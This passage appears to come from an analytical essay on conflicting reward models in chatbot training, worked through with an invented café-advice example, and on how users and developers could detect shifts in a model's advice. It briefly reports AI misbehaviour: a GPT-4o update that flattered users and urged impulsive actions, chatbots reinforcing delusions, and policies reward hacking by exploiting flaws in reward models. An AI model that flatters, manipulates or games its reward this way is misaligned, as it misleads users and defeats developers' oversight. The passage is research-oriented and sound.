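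A penalty smooths the jump. With β at 0.25, moving w from 0.74 to 0.76 raises the frank reply's probability only from 48 to 52 percent. Xu also proves a limit on how much probability can move between answers when training includes a bonus for randomness of weight α:

shift in probability ≤ largest change in reward / (2α(1 − γ))

Here γ is the discount on future reward. When all replies start out equally likely, a KL penalty works exactly like this bonus. If the whole reply counts as one step, γ is 0. In the example, no reply's reward changes by more than 0.04, so the limit is 8 percentage points, and the actual shift is about 4. The guarantee is much weaker when each token counts as a step, as in Xu's description of language models. With γ at 0.99, the limit becomes 800 percentage points, which is too large to rule out any shift.

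Xu also tested a 72-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. Xu trained it on safety, human-values and general prompts, using a separate reward model for each type. A second run used the same data but a slightly modified safety reward model, and Xu reports large changes across safety and human-values benchmarks. For a third run, Xu restored the first safety reward model but removed about 200 prompts that annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal, and the results again changed considerably.

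The third run suggests that prompts on the border between categories have a large influence on the policy. But Xu describes only one trained model for each condition and notes that random noise in training makes results vary between runs, so it is unclear how much of either change came from the modification. The experiment also does not show how much the modified reward model's scores differed from the original's. It is therefore only limited evidence that small changes in reward cause large changes in behaviour in practice, although the mathematics shows that they can.

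### Replacing an old reward model

When a developer replaces one reward model with another during training, the policy moves towards the new model's preferences. How much it keeps of the old model's preferences depends on the KL penalty. If the developer switches from the frankness-trained model to the tact-trained one and the penalty still measures distance from the original starting model, the best policy is 88 percent gentle, the same as if the frankness-trained model had never been used.

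Some developers instead measure distance from the policy at the end of the previous round. The second round then multiplies the first round's probabilities by exp(score/β), which has the same effect as adding the two models' scores. The totals are 2 for the frank reply, 2 for the gentle one and 3 for the compromise, so the policy produces the compromise 96 percent of the time. Each further round with the tact-trained model adds its scores again. The gentle reply becomes as likely as the compromise after the third round with that model and reaches 88 percent after the fourth.

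These are the best possible policies, and actual training may stop short of them. Policy-gradient training can reward only replies that the policy writes, and after the first round the policy writes a gentle reply about once in 3,400 answers. With eight answers to each prompt, the tact-trained model would score a gentle reply roughly once every 420 prompts. The policy already writes the compromise 12 percent of the time, so training would probably make the compromise more common first. A developer who stopped early could end up with a chatbot that favours the compromise, even under the penalty that ultimately favours gentle replies.

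### When only the order counts

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses only the order of two answers. If the developer draws a reward model at random for each pair, the answer that model scores higher becomes the winner.

| Pair | Winner under the frankness-trained model | Winner under the tact-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Frank and gentle | Frank | Gentle |
| Frank and compromise | Frank | Compromise |
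| Gentle and compromise | Compromise | Gentle |

Every pair splits evenly, so DPO learns no preference and the policy stays where it started, with each reply at 33 percent. The compromise loses its advantage because the labels record one win each for it and the frank reply, even though the frankness-trained model scores it only 0.5 below the frank reply and the tact-trained model scores it 1.5 above.

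Drawing the labels at random with the Bradley–Terry probabilities would restore most of the compromise reply's advantage. The compromise would then win about 60 percent of its comparisons with each of the other replies, because the tact-trained model would choose it over the frank reply more reliably than the frankness-trained model would choose the frank reply over it. With β at 0.25, DPO would give the compromise a probability of 71 percent.

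Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects the labels but is missing from the training data "hidden context". Their examples include datasets labelled by different criteria and differences between annotators, and the identity of a randomly drawn reward model also fits the definition. They prove that standard preference learning combines the hidden contexts by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores an answer by the probability that it beats another answer drawn at random from the data. All three café replies win half their comparisons, so they tie.

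*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) adapts the result to DPO. Given enough data, DPO raises the probability of the answers with the highest Borda counts the most, relative to the reference model. Ranking answers by Borda count can give a different order from ranking them by average reward.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* says that the Borda count favours answers that no group strongly objects to over polarising ones. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives a counterexample in which the compromise answer has the highest total utility but loses. It gets a Borda total of 3, while the winner gets 4 and the third option gets 2.

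The café replies produce the same totals if the frankness-trained model supplies two labels for every one from the tact-trained model. Each ranking gives 2 points for first place and 1 for second. The frank reply gets 2 + 2 + 0 = 4, the compromise 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and the gentle reply 0 + 0 + 2 = 2. Yet the weighted mean score is still highest for the compromise, at 1.5 compared with 1.33 for the frank reply. The choice of training method therefore decides which reply the policy favours:

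| Training with a 2:1 mix | Frank | Gentle | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on scores | 33% | 2% | 65% |
| DPO on winners and losers | 85% | 2% | 13% |

Both rows assume a β of 0.25 and, for DPO, equal numbers of each pair. The Borda count favours a compromise if it beats enough of the other answers, regardless of how narrowly it loses to the rest.

The result also depends on which other replies are in the data. For example, the two reward models might again be used equally, but with a fourth reply added that is a blunter version of the frank one. The frankness-trained model ranks the blunt reply just below the frank one, and the tact-trained model ranks it last. The frank reply beats the blunt one under both models, so it now wins four of its six comparisons, while the gentle reply and the compromise each win three. DPO would now favour frankness, although neither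 reward model has changed. A policy that happens to write many blunt replies could shift its own training in this way.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes a way to recover human annotators' average reward from pooled, anonymous choices by also recording how long each choice took. It assumes that people choose faster when their preferences are stronger. Developers who label pairs with reward models can measure preference strength more directly, from the gap between the two responses' scores, but ordinary DPO ignores this gap.

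### Routers that learn which model to use

Two published systems train a router to choose the reward model, and both use DPO.

*LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of reward model as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines while playing them. For each batch of prompts, a router chooses one of four reward models. It predicts from the prompts how useful each reward model will be, measured by the policy's training loss on the batch (lower is better), and adds a bonus for models it has tried less often on similar prompts. The chosen model labels pairs of the policy's answers, the policy trains on them, and the router updates its predictions.

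Nguyen and colleagues regard a low loss as a sign of clear and consistent labels. But the loss may also be low because the labels favour the kind of reply that training has already made more likely. If the tact-trained model labels the first few batches, the policy shifts towards gentle replies. Further labels favouring gentle replies are then easier to fit than labels favouring frank ones, which makes the router more likely to choose the tact-trained model again. Wu and Lu report that this type of router often settles on a single reward model after a few batches. They attribute this to the router having few observations of each model and to prompts that look alike to it.

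Wu and Lu's own router, BayesianRouter, starts with estimates of each reward model's strengths from about 50,000 human-labelled pairs. During policy training, it keeps a range of plausible estimates of each model's usefulness, draws one at random from each range and picks the model with the highest draw. This gives models with more uncertain estimates more chances to be picked. It then updates the estimates using the policy's loss, as LASeR does.

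The table shows results from the two sets of experiments. The first column of figures is average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. The second is the win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following judged by GPT-4. The two columns come from experiments with different reward models and are not comparable.

| Source of labels | Nguyen and colleagues: accuracy | Wu and Lu: win rate |
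|---|---|---|
| One reward model, average over four | 73.6% | 59.4% |
| One reward model, best | 74.9% | 61.9% |
| Randomly chosen reward model | 74.7% | 58.4% |
| All four combined | 73.7% | 60.8% |
| LASeR | 76.3% | 60.5% |
| BayesianRouter | – | 63.2% |

In the first column, "best" means the top model on a public leaderboard and "combined" means the mean score. In the second column, "best" means the model that turned out best and "combined" means a majority vote.

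Each router beat every alternative here in its own developers' tests, but it beat the best single model by only one to two points. LASeR also took about half as long to train as the mean-score ensemble. Random choice did better than the average single model in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments but worse on all five of Wu and Lu's benchmarks. Nguyen and colleagues picked a random model for each batch, while Wu and Lu picked one for each pair, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to tell whether this explains the conflicting results.

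The reward models in these pools were not close substitutes. On a multiple-choice benchmark, Nguyen and colleagues found that agreement between the Qwen-based model's rankings and those of the other models ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. Disagreement appeared to be greater on real users' varied requests. They attribute LASeR's success to avoiding conflicting signals by using one model at a time. That is true within a batch, but the next batch may use a model that ranks the same kind of reply in the opposite order.

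Both routers are designed to improve performance or label accuracy, not to keep values consistent. Wu and Lu replayed 2,939 human-labelled pairs and measured how often the reward model chosen by BayesianRouter agreed with the human label. It agreed 88.2 percent of the time, compared with 87.7 percent for the best single model. Accuracy is a sensible goal for mathematics problems, but for the café replies it only means agreeing with whoever labelled the data. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that LASeR does not address safety, fairness or bias in its choice of model. A router could use the frankness-trained model for one question about leaving a job and the tact-trained model for the next, and neither paper's benchmarks would detect it.

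## Would users notice the shifting priorities?

Users see a chatbot's answers but not the scores behind them. What they could notice depends mainly on when the developer switches reward models.

| When the developer switches | What a user could notice |
|---|---|
| While choosing among finished answers | Different advice on asking the same question again |
| At random during training | Nothing unusual, because everyone gets the same trained policy |
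| By topic during training | Frank advice about careers and gentle advice about relationships |
| Between regions or languages | Consistent advice at home, but different advice for a friend abroad |
| In an update | A change of character from one day to the next |

Suppose the café user asks the same question twice, in separate chats. If the system tosses a coin each time to choose between the frankness-trained and tact-trained policies, the two replies differ about 60 percent of the time. With a single policy trained on the mean score, they differ about 36 percent of the time. (These figures and the ones below follow from the invented scores and a β of 0.25.) Outright reversals, where one reply is frank and the other gentle, happen 39 percent of the time with the coin toss and 2 percent with the mean score. Most changes under the mean score are between the compromise reply and the frank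 or gentle one, which the user may take for a change of emphasis.

A developer could hide nearly all of these shifts by assigning each user permanently to one of the two policies. One person's replies would then differ 21 percent of the time and almost never reverse. Two friends who compared replies would be more likely to notice, because their replies would differ 60 percent of the time if the developer assigned each of them at random.

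If the developer switches reward models only during training, every user gets the same fixed policy, whose answers to a repeated question may or may not vary more than usual. For example, if a coin toss chooses the reward model for each pair in DPO, the café policy ends up with no preference among the three replies, so asking twice gives different replies 67 percent of the time. That is more often than if a coin toss chose between two finished policies each time, so varied answers do not prove that the system is switching anything during use.

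Routing by topic is harder to spot because the advice on each topic is consistent. To notice it, a user would have to describe the same plan once as a career move and once as a disagreement with a spouse, then compare the replies. Someone who writes in two languages could compare regional versions in a similar way. But there may be little difference to notice if annotators in different countries agree, as the Americans and Germans in Ali and colleagues' study mostly did.

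### Other causes of changing advice

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so their answers vary even when nothing else changes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to predict which emoji goes with a tweet in *Do LLMs Have Values?*. They kept all settings fixed and set the temperature, which controls randomness, to only 0.2. Over five runs, more than half of the queries received inconsistent answers, while answers to mathematics problems stayed highly consistent. Several emojis can suit a tweet equally well, though, so this task may exaggerate how much a chatbot's advice would vary.

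Moral judgements can be much steadier. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Claude models gave the same answer 97.5 to 98.8 percent of the time when given an identical prompt two to four weeks later. A GPT model did so 85.6 percent of the time after a few days.

Models' answers also depend on context. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that describing a situation with strong social norms significantly shifted answers on eight of ten value dimensions. A café user who mentions that their family disapproves may get different advice for that reason alone.

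The developer's instructions to the chatbot, called the system prompt, can also change its priorities. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT with the versions OpenAI offers to programmers through an interface called an API. In the 20-turn test conversations, another language model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o referred this simulated user to outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API, even though OpenAI presents the two versions as equivalent. A system prompt or a moderation filter could explain the gap, but the researchers couldn't see either.

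Finally, the service may switch to another language model. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI sends especially sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, so a café user who sounds desperate about money might get a reply from a different model. Some users resent this. A Reddit user complains, "I pick the model I want and it ignores me," in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of reactions to model releases.

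### Two cases from OpenAI

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with changes involving memory and fresher data, "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

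This case supports the claim that changing the mix of rewards can change a chatbot's priorities. But OpenAI added a signal instead of swapping one reward model for another, and it describes no experiment that isolates the new signal's effect. It also doesn't say whose preferences the primary signal reflects, so the case is not evidence about different annotator pools.

Users can notice an unannounced change if it is large enough, but they may also approve of it. Before OpenAI launched the update, users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, while some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance. Within two days of completing the release, it concluded from user feedback and internal signals that the model was misbehaving. But a user who is warmly encouraged to open a café has no reason to suspect that last week's version would have warned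 them about the rent.

OpenAI first reduced GPT‑4o's sycophancy by changing the system prompt, then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous model. The prompt change illustrates that rewards and instructions can both affect the same behaviour, so a user can't infer which of them the developer changed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also acknowledged that a single default personality could not suit all of its 500 million weekly users.

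The other case shows that a reward applied in one setting can affect behaviour elsewhere. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI had trained using a separate reward signal. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), this signal happened to favour metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. During training, however, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions.

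OpenAI attributes part of the spread to a feedback loop in which it reused the models' own answers as training examples. If a developer rewarded frankness only on career questions, the frankness could spread to questions about relationships in the same way. Users would then see less contrast between topics than the developer's routing rule alone would produce.

Users complained about overfamiliar language after the launch of GPT-5.1, when use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent, but OpenAI took months to find the cause. A slight loss of caution in financial advice would be harder to find than an odd word, which is easy to search for and count. OpenAI does not mention different annotator pools in this case.

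### Complaints about a changed character

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many protested on social media under #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the old model as an option within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other tasks. Some users called GPT-5 less creative or said it ignored their emotions.

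These posts show that people can experience a new model as a change of character, but not how many users would have noticed without being told. OpenAI had announced the replacement, and the hashtag attracted people who wanted the old model back. Many also objected to losing the choice of model, and they could have done so even if they found no fault in GPT-5's answers.

In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. They ran three OpenAI models through 14 scripted emotional conversations, five times each, and scored the replies from 1 to 10 with their company's automated tool.

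| Quality | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

The empathy scores did not differ significantly. For each of the other two qualities, Cliff's delta was about 0.36. This means that if someone drew one conversation from each model at random, the one from the better-scoring model would score higher about 36 percentage points more often than it would score lower.

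Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in how the models handle safety for a loss of empathy. But they didn't ask any users. They also tested GPT-5-mini, the smallest model of its generation, through the API and with their own system prompt. All three models had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10, so the tool had little room to show a difference in warmth. The users may have noticed a real loss of empathy that the tool missed.

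Other changes happen without an announcement. In October 2025, Kirgis and colleagues repeated another team's August test of GPT-5, using the same API name. In August, harmful behaviours such as reinforcing delusions had been about ten times as common as helpful ones such as pushing back, but in October the helpful behaviours were more common by a similar factor. GPT-4o's results barely changed, so differences in how the two teams ran the test are unlikely to explain the reversal.

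In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) looked for such changes in ordinary chat services. Twice a day for 30 days, Vasilyev had five chatbot configurations rate the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions and 15 possible reforms. The ratings shifted with three changes in the services that were barely visible or invisible in the interface. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 reported a later knowledge cutoff than usual on six days, and its ratings changed on exactly those days. Vasilyev found these shifts with 110 ratings a day from each configuration, far more than an ordinary user would collect. Neither study could establish whether the developer had changed a reward model.

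### How people respond to inconsistent advice

People may not notice that an adviser is consistently bad unless they learn the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments in which people discussed difficult factual and reasoning questions with an AI adviser. The first had 123 participants. The adviser always argued for the right answer in some groups and for a wrong one in others.

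| Did participants learn the right answers? | Persuaded by the accurate adviser | Persuaded by the inaccurate adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 67% | 21% |
| No | 38% | 48% |

Jones and colleagues treat the two advisers as equally persuasive when participants received no feedback. The café user is in a similar position. It may take a year to learn whether the business will survive, and even then they won't know how the other choice would have turned out. But the experiments used questions with correct answers, whereas a shift from frankness to tact can happen without any factual error.

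People react to some inconsistencies they can see. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) showed 308 people answers to factual questions in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Participants agreed with wrong answers 83.3 percent of the time when the explanation was consistent, but only 69.7 percent of the time when it contradicted itself. Only three explanations contained contradictions, each for a different question, so the questions may account for part of the difference. Contradictions within one answer are easier to notice than a change between two chats a month apart.

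In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) tested a situation closer to the café case. They showed each of 19 people ten GPT-4 answers to one of four questions and told them to imagine they had asked it ten separate times. One of the questions asked for advice on work–life balance. They found no statistically significant effects on trust, but with only four or five people per question they could easily have missed one. In interviews, one participant said that disagreement among the answers would lower their trust, but also took the variety as a sign that the model was knowledgeable.

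A chatbot can also influence people's values without their noticing its aim. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed some moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their judgements and other scenarios with a neutral chatbot. The persuasive chatbot shifted their judgements by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, and the effect was larger two weeks later. Participants were unaware of its purpose and rated both chatbots equally likable and convincing. Deliberate persuasion is probably stronger than the slant a reward model adds, so these effect sizes can't be applied to the café example. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also cites earlier evidence that AI advice can sway moral judgements even when the advice is inconsistent.

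None of these studies isolates the effect of a reward model, so they can't say how often users would notice a swap.

### Finding the cause

A developer can separate the possible causes by testing a fixed set of prompts:

1. Log the language model version, system prompt, sampling settings and any reward model that helped choose each answer. During training, log which reward model scored each prompt.
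2. Ask every prompt many times in fresh chats without changing anything, to measure the normal variation.
3. Ask the same questions in different words, to measure sensitivity to wording.
4. Change one component, keep the others fixed and repeat the test.

If a reward model chooses among finished answers, the developer can save those answers and have each reward model choose from the same set. Any difference in the choice then comes from the reward models. If the reward model was used only in training, the developer has to train new policies that differ only in the reward model, with several random seeds for each.

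Before doing that, the developer can check which reward signals give higher scores to the new behaviour. OpenAI did this for the goblins by comparing the scores of answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The Nerdy reward scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets. A developer investigating a sudden loss of frankness could compare the scores of frank and gentle saved replies in the same way.

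Small details of a test can make a chatbot appear to have changed. When Vasilyev ran an identical prompt twice on the same day, a chatbot's ratings of presidential actions differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.55 points on a scale from −5 to +5. Ratings from consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points. Vasilyev attributes most of this increase to the order of the items, which changed daily. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias* recommends repeating some of the original prompts before combining data from different dates.

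More repetitions allow the test to detect smaller changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier studies of drift did not report the smallest change they could detect. In the café example, asking five times would produce both frank and gentle replies 89 percent of the time if a coin toss chose the policy, but 16 percent of the time under the mean-score policy. Subtler changes take far more data to detect. If an update raised the share of frank replies from 50 to 60 percent, a developer would need about 385 independent answers from each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change with a standard 5 percent significance test.

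Outside auditors can also repeat and reword prompts, but they can't see the logs or replace individual components. They can establish that the advice changed and roughly when, but they need the developer's records to tell whether the cause was a new reward model or a new system prompt.

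## How can conflicting reward models be reconciled?

A developer who still has the original preference labels can reconcile two conflicting reward models by correcting the data and training one new model. If only the finished models are available, the developer can average their weights or combine their scores with a formula. Researchers designed most of these methods to remove errors, so they work best when one model is wrong. When the two groups of annotators want different things, each method favours one group or a compromise between them, and the developer may not notice which.

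### Going back to the labels

If annotators read the instructions differently, the developer can rewrite the instructions and collect new labels. For the café question, the instructions could tell annotators to prefer a reply that names a serious financial risk, even if the user won't welcome it. Both pools might then choose the frank reply, but only because the developer had chosen frankness over tact.

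Relabelling costs less, because only the contested items need new labels. It works well when the disagreement comes from careless labelling. If everyone prefers the frank reply but marks it only 80 percent of the time, the majority of five new annotators will choose it 94 percent of the time. If people are evenly split, the majority is equally likely to choose either reply, and the model is trained on the result as if it were a settled preference. Votes of three to two would occur 26 percent of the time with careless annotators and 63 percent with an even split, so vote counts can help distinguish the two cases over many items, but not on a single one. The developer also has to recruit the new annotators from both pools, or relabelling will extend one pool's preferences to the other's items.

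A developer who has both datasets can also combine them and train a single reward model. If both pools label the three café replies equally often, with the Bradley–Terry probabilities, the combined model scores the compromise 0.4 above each of the others. But a larger dataset has more influence on the result. If the pool that values frankness supplies four times as many labels, the frank reply scores highest, even though nobody decided that this pool should count for more. Weighting the labels by pool prevents this, but the developer then has to choose the weights.

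Combining the datasets also does little to resolve the conflict if each group of annotators labelled a different kind of prompt. Suppose one group labelled only career questions and preferred frank answers, while the other labelled only relationship questions and preferred tactful ones. A model trained on both datasets can fit them by learning a different preference for each topic. The conflict then remains inside one model, where it is harder to find.

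*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a reward model trained on aggregated preferences can't distinguish items everyone agrees on from items that split people evenly. Zhang and colleagues' results for contested pairs largely support this. Even with enough labels to bring the score difference for an evenly split pair to zero, the model couldn't distinguish the split from general indifference.

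Some methods pool the data without forcing it into one set of preferences. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for simulated robots that blends scores from several specialised parts, or experts, differently for each sequence of movements. It predicted preferences more reliably than single-model alternatives when the labels were noisy and contradictory. But the blend depends on the movements, not on who is judging them, so if two pools disagree about the same café reply, a model of this kind still gives that reply one score.

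Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, kept track of who gave each label. They trained a reward model for each of the five people who had labelled the most pairs in a dataset of Reddit summaries, with 5,373 pairs each. The five models shared the frozen lower 70 percent of a language model's layers and had separate final layers. In another version, they sorted the five people into two clusters, assigning each person to the cluster whose model best predicted their choices. With Llama 3 8B, both versions predicted the labellers' choices significantly better than one model trained in the usual way. Some of what a single pooled model treats as noise is therefore predictable once the developer knows who is choosing. The developer again has several reward models, but they share a base model and most of their structure,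 so their remaining differences better reflect how the labellers differ.

### Averaging the weights

Without the preference labels, a developer can still combine two reward models of the same design by averaging their corresponding weights. This produces a single reward model that takes no more compute to run than either original. Ramé and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, WARM, in 2024.

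If two reward models share a frozen language model and differ only in a linear scoring layer, averaging their weights gives exactly the same scores as averaging their outputs. The averaged model picks the compromise in the café example but, as with any raw average, the model with larger scores has more influence.

If the models differ in more than the last layer, averaging their weights can destroy what they have in common. For example, a network that multiplies its input by u and then by v returns the input unchanged whether u and v are both 1 or both −1. Averaging those two networks gives u = v = 0, so the result scores every input at zero even though the originals always agreed. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point are less likely to differ in this way. Eisenstein and colleagues note that WARM covers only such models. It can't directly merge a Llama-based reward model with a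 Gemma-based one.

Even when averaging reward models works, it treats differences between preference datasets like differences between random seeds. Averaging out seed differences is useful because it makes the model smoother and more stable. But when the differences come from the datasets, the developer has compromised between the datasets' values without keeping a record of where they disagreed.

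### Combining the scores

A developer who can only run the models, and so has only their scores to work with, usually puts the scores on a common scale and then applies an aggregation rule. Either step can change which reply ranks first. The table shows which café reply comes first under each rule, with the original scores and with two changes that preserve the tact-trained model's own ranking.

| Rule | Original scores | Tact-trained scores × 4 | Tact-trained scores + 10 |
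|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Compromise | Gentle | Compromise |
| Minimum | Compromise | Compromise | Frank |
| Maximum | Frank and gentle tie | Gentle | Gentle |
| Mean after standardising | Compromise | Compromise | Compromise |

Multiplying the tact-trained model's scores by 4 raises the gentle reply's mean score to 4.0 and the compromise's to 3.75. Any multiplier above 3 puts the gentle reply ahead of the compromise. Adding 10 to the tact-trained model's scores instead doesn't change which reply has the highest mean, but it makes the frankness-trained model's score the lower one for every reply, so selecting by minimum score depends only on that model. Selecting by maximum score never yields the compromise, because one of the models always scores another reply at least as high.

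If the developer standardises each model's scores, as GRPO does, the compromise gets a mean score of 0.39 and the other replies get −0.20, whichever version of the scores the developer starts with.

However, the standard deviation depends on which replies are in the group. Suppose the policy also writes an insulting version of the frank reply, which the frankness-trained model scores 1.0 and the tact-trained model −10. The insult greatly increases the spread of the tact-trained model's scores, so dividing by that spread shrinks its preferences among the other three replies. Although nobody would choose the insult, adding it puts the frank reply first, with a mean standardised score of 1.35 against 1.17 for the compromise (calculated without subtracting the averages, which doesn't affect the order). A developer can avoid this by centring the scores for each prompt but dividing each model's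 scores by its typical spread over many prompts.

Standardising the scores assumes that both pools of annotators care equally strongly on average. Carelessness and indifference both shrink score gaps, so standardising can give careless labels as much weight as careful ones, or exaggerate weak preferences.

Standardising scores doesn't remove real conflicts, and no formula for combining them can select a compromise that the policy never writes. If the policy doesn't write the compromise reply to the café question, the frank and gentle replies tie on mean score.

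Comparing reward models on the policy's own answers shows how easily one policy can satisfy both. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) compared pairs of reward models with different aims, using answers from a policy that had not yet trained on either. On dialogue, the two reward models systematically ranked answers in opposite orders, so improving one score usually lowered the other. On summaries, they agreed on about half of the answer pairs, as two unrelated rankings would. For the reward models closest to unrelated, training a separate policy for each weighting of the two rewards produced policies that barely differed. Many answers score well on both rewards when agreement is near 50 percent, but few do when it is well below that, so the two cases call for different responses.

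### What averaging can fix

Ensembles of reward models became popular as a defence against reward hacking, in which a policy produces answers that score well because of flaws in the reward model. If five models make different mistakes, an answer that one of them overrates will get a low score from the others.

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues tested several rules for combining the scores of five reward models. They used the scores to pick the best of several summaries, then used a larger reward model to judge whether the pick beat the starting policy's summary. The pick won 85.3 percent of the time with a typical single model, 87.3 percent with the mean of five models that differed only in fine-tuning, and 90 percent with the mean of five that also differed in pretraining. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse.

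The ensembles did not correct mistakes that all five models shared, because averaging their scores still gave those mistakes a high score. After training for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers were lists, compared with about 8 percent of the answers in the preference data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of the summaries. Training for factual accuracy made summaries short and removed their numbers, presumably because a summary with little information contains few errors.

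Plain averaging has done less well in later work with more varied models. In the routing experiments described earlier, Nguyen and colleagues found that the mean of four reward models did worse than the best single one, and Wu and Lu found the same for a majority vote. Averaging helps when models are about equally good and err independently, but if one is clearly better, the others pull the average away from its more accurate scores.

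None of these experiments used models from pools with different values. Averaging such models would still remove each model's random errors, but the result would mix two preferences that may both be accurate. The café compromise has the highest average score because both pools like it fairly well, not because averaging corrected any mistakes.

### Between the minimum and the maximum

The mean, minimum and maximum all belong to a family of rules that Park and colleagues adapted from social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences into a group decision. For N reward models with scores r₁ to r_N, the rule is

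combined score = (1/α) × log( (1/N) × Σ exp(α × rᵢ) )

The developer chooses α. At zero, the rule becomes the mean. As α falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum, and as α rises towards infinity, it approaches the maximum. The compromise always gets 1.5 in the café example because both models give it that score. The score of the frank reply, like that of the gentle one, depends on α:

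| α | Frank or gentle reply | Compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Minus infinity (minimum) | 0.00 | 1.50 |
| −1 | 0.57 | 1.50 |
| 0 (mean) | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.66 | 1.50 |
| Infinity (maximum) | 2.00 | 1.50 |

The compromise wins as long as α is below about 1.22. That threshold applies only to this example, because it depends on the unit of the scores. If both models' scores were doubled, with their rankings unchanged and α still 1, the frank reply would win with 3.33 to the compromise's 3.00.

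Park and colleagues justify the family with six axioms. One is translation independence, which lets a developer add the same constant to every model's scores without changing the result. The result can still change if only one model's scores shift, as in the table of rules above. Scale independence is not among the six, so the developer has to fix the unit of the scores before combining them.

Another axiom, the Pigou–Dalton principle, requires that moving reward from a better-off group to a worse-off one not lower the combined score. It holds only when α is zero or negative, because a positive α gives an unequal split a higher combined score than an equal split of the same total. At α = 1, for example, scores of 2 and 0 combine to 1.43, while scores of 1 and 1 combine to 1.00.

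Labellers can also misreport their preferences to get their way. In the paper's example, one labeller gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B 0.4, while all the others give A 0.2 and B 0.8. The rule takes the lowest probability for each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1, so honest reports give A one third. If the lone labeller instead reports 13/15 for A and 2/15 for B, the lowest values become 0.2 and 2/15, and A gets 0.6, which is that labeller's true probability, however many others there are.

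The proposed remedy charges each labeller for the harm their report does to the others, as in some auctions. Park and colleagues prove that honesty is then always the best strategy. They suggest that a regulator could impose such charges or that a company could adjust labellers' pay, but they didn't test either. Dishonest reporting would also be a problem in a system where each group runs its own reward model. If the system averaged raw scores, a group could get its favourite reply by multiplying its scores by 4, though standardising the scores would prevent that particular manipulation.

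The experiments provide little evidence about which α is best. Park and colleagues tried five values of α and present sample outputs. Their reward models scored summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence, rather than representing different groups of people.

### Groups that keep their data private

In the federated system that Srewa and colleagues studied in 2025, the central server receives only scores from the groups. To compare rules for combining these scores, they trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 2,554 questions from the Pew Research Center's global surveys, treating each country as a group. The model had to predict how popular each answer option was or rank the options. Each country's score measured how closely the model's output matched that country's opinions.

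They proposed an adaptive rule that pays more attention to countries the policy has served badly. The server first calculates a fairness index, which is 1 when all countries give the same score and falls as the scores spread out:

fairness = 1 / (1 + (standard deviation / mean)²)

averaged over questions. If the index is at least 0.9, the server uses the plain mean. Otherwise it uses a modified version of Park and colleagues' formula with a separate α for each country.

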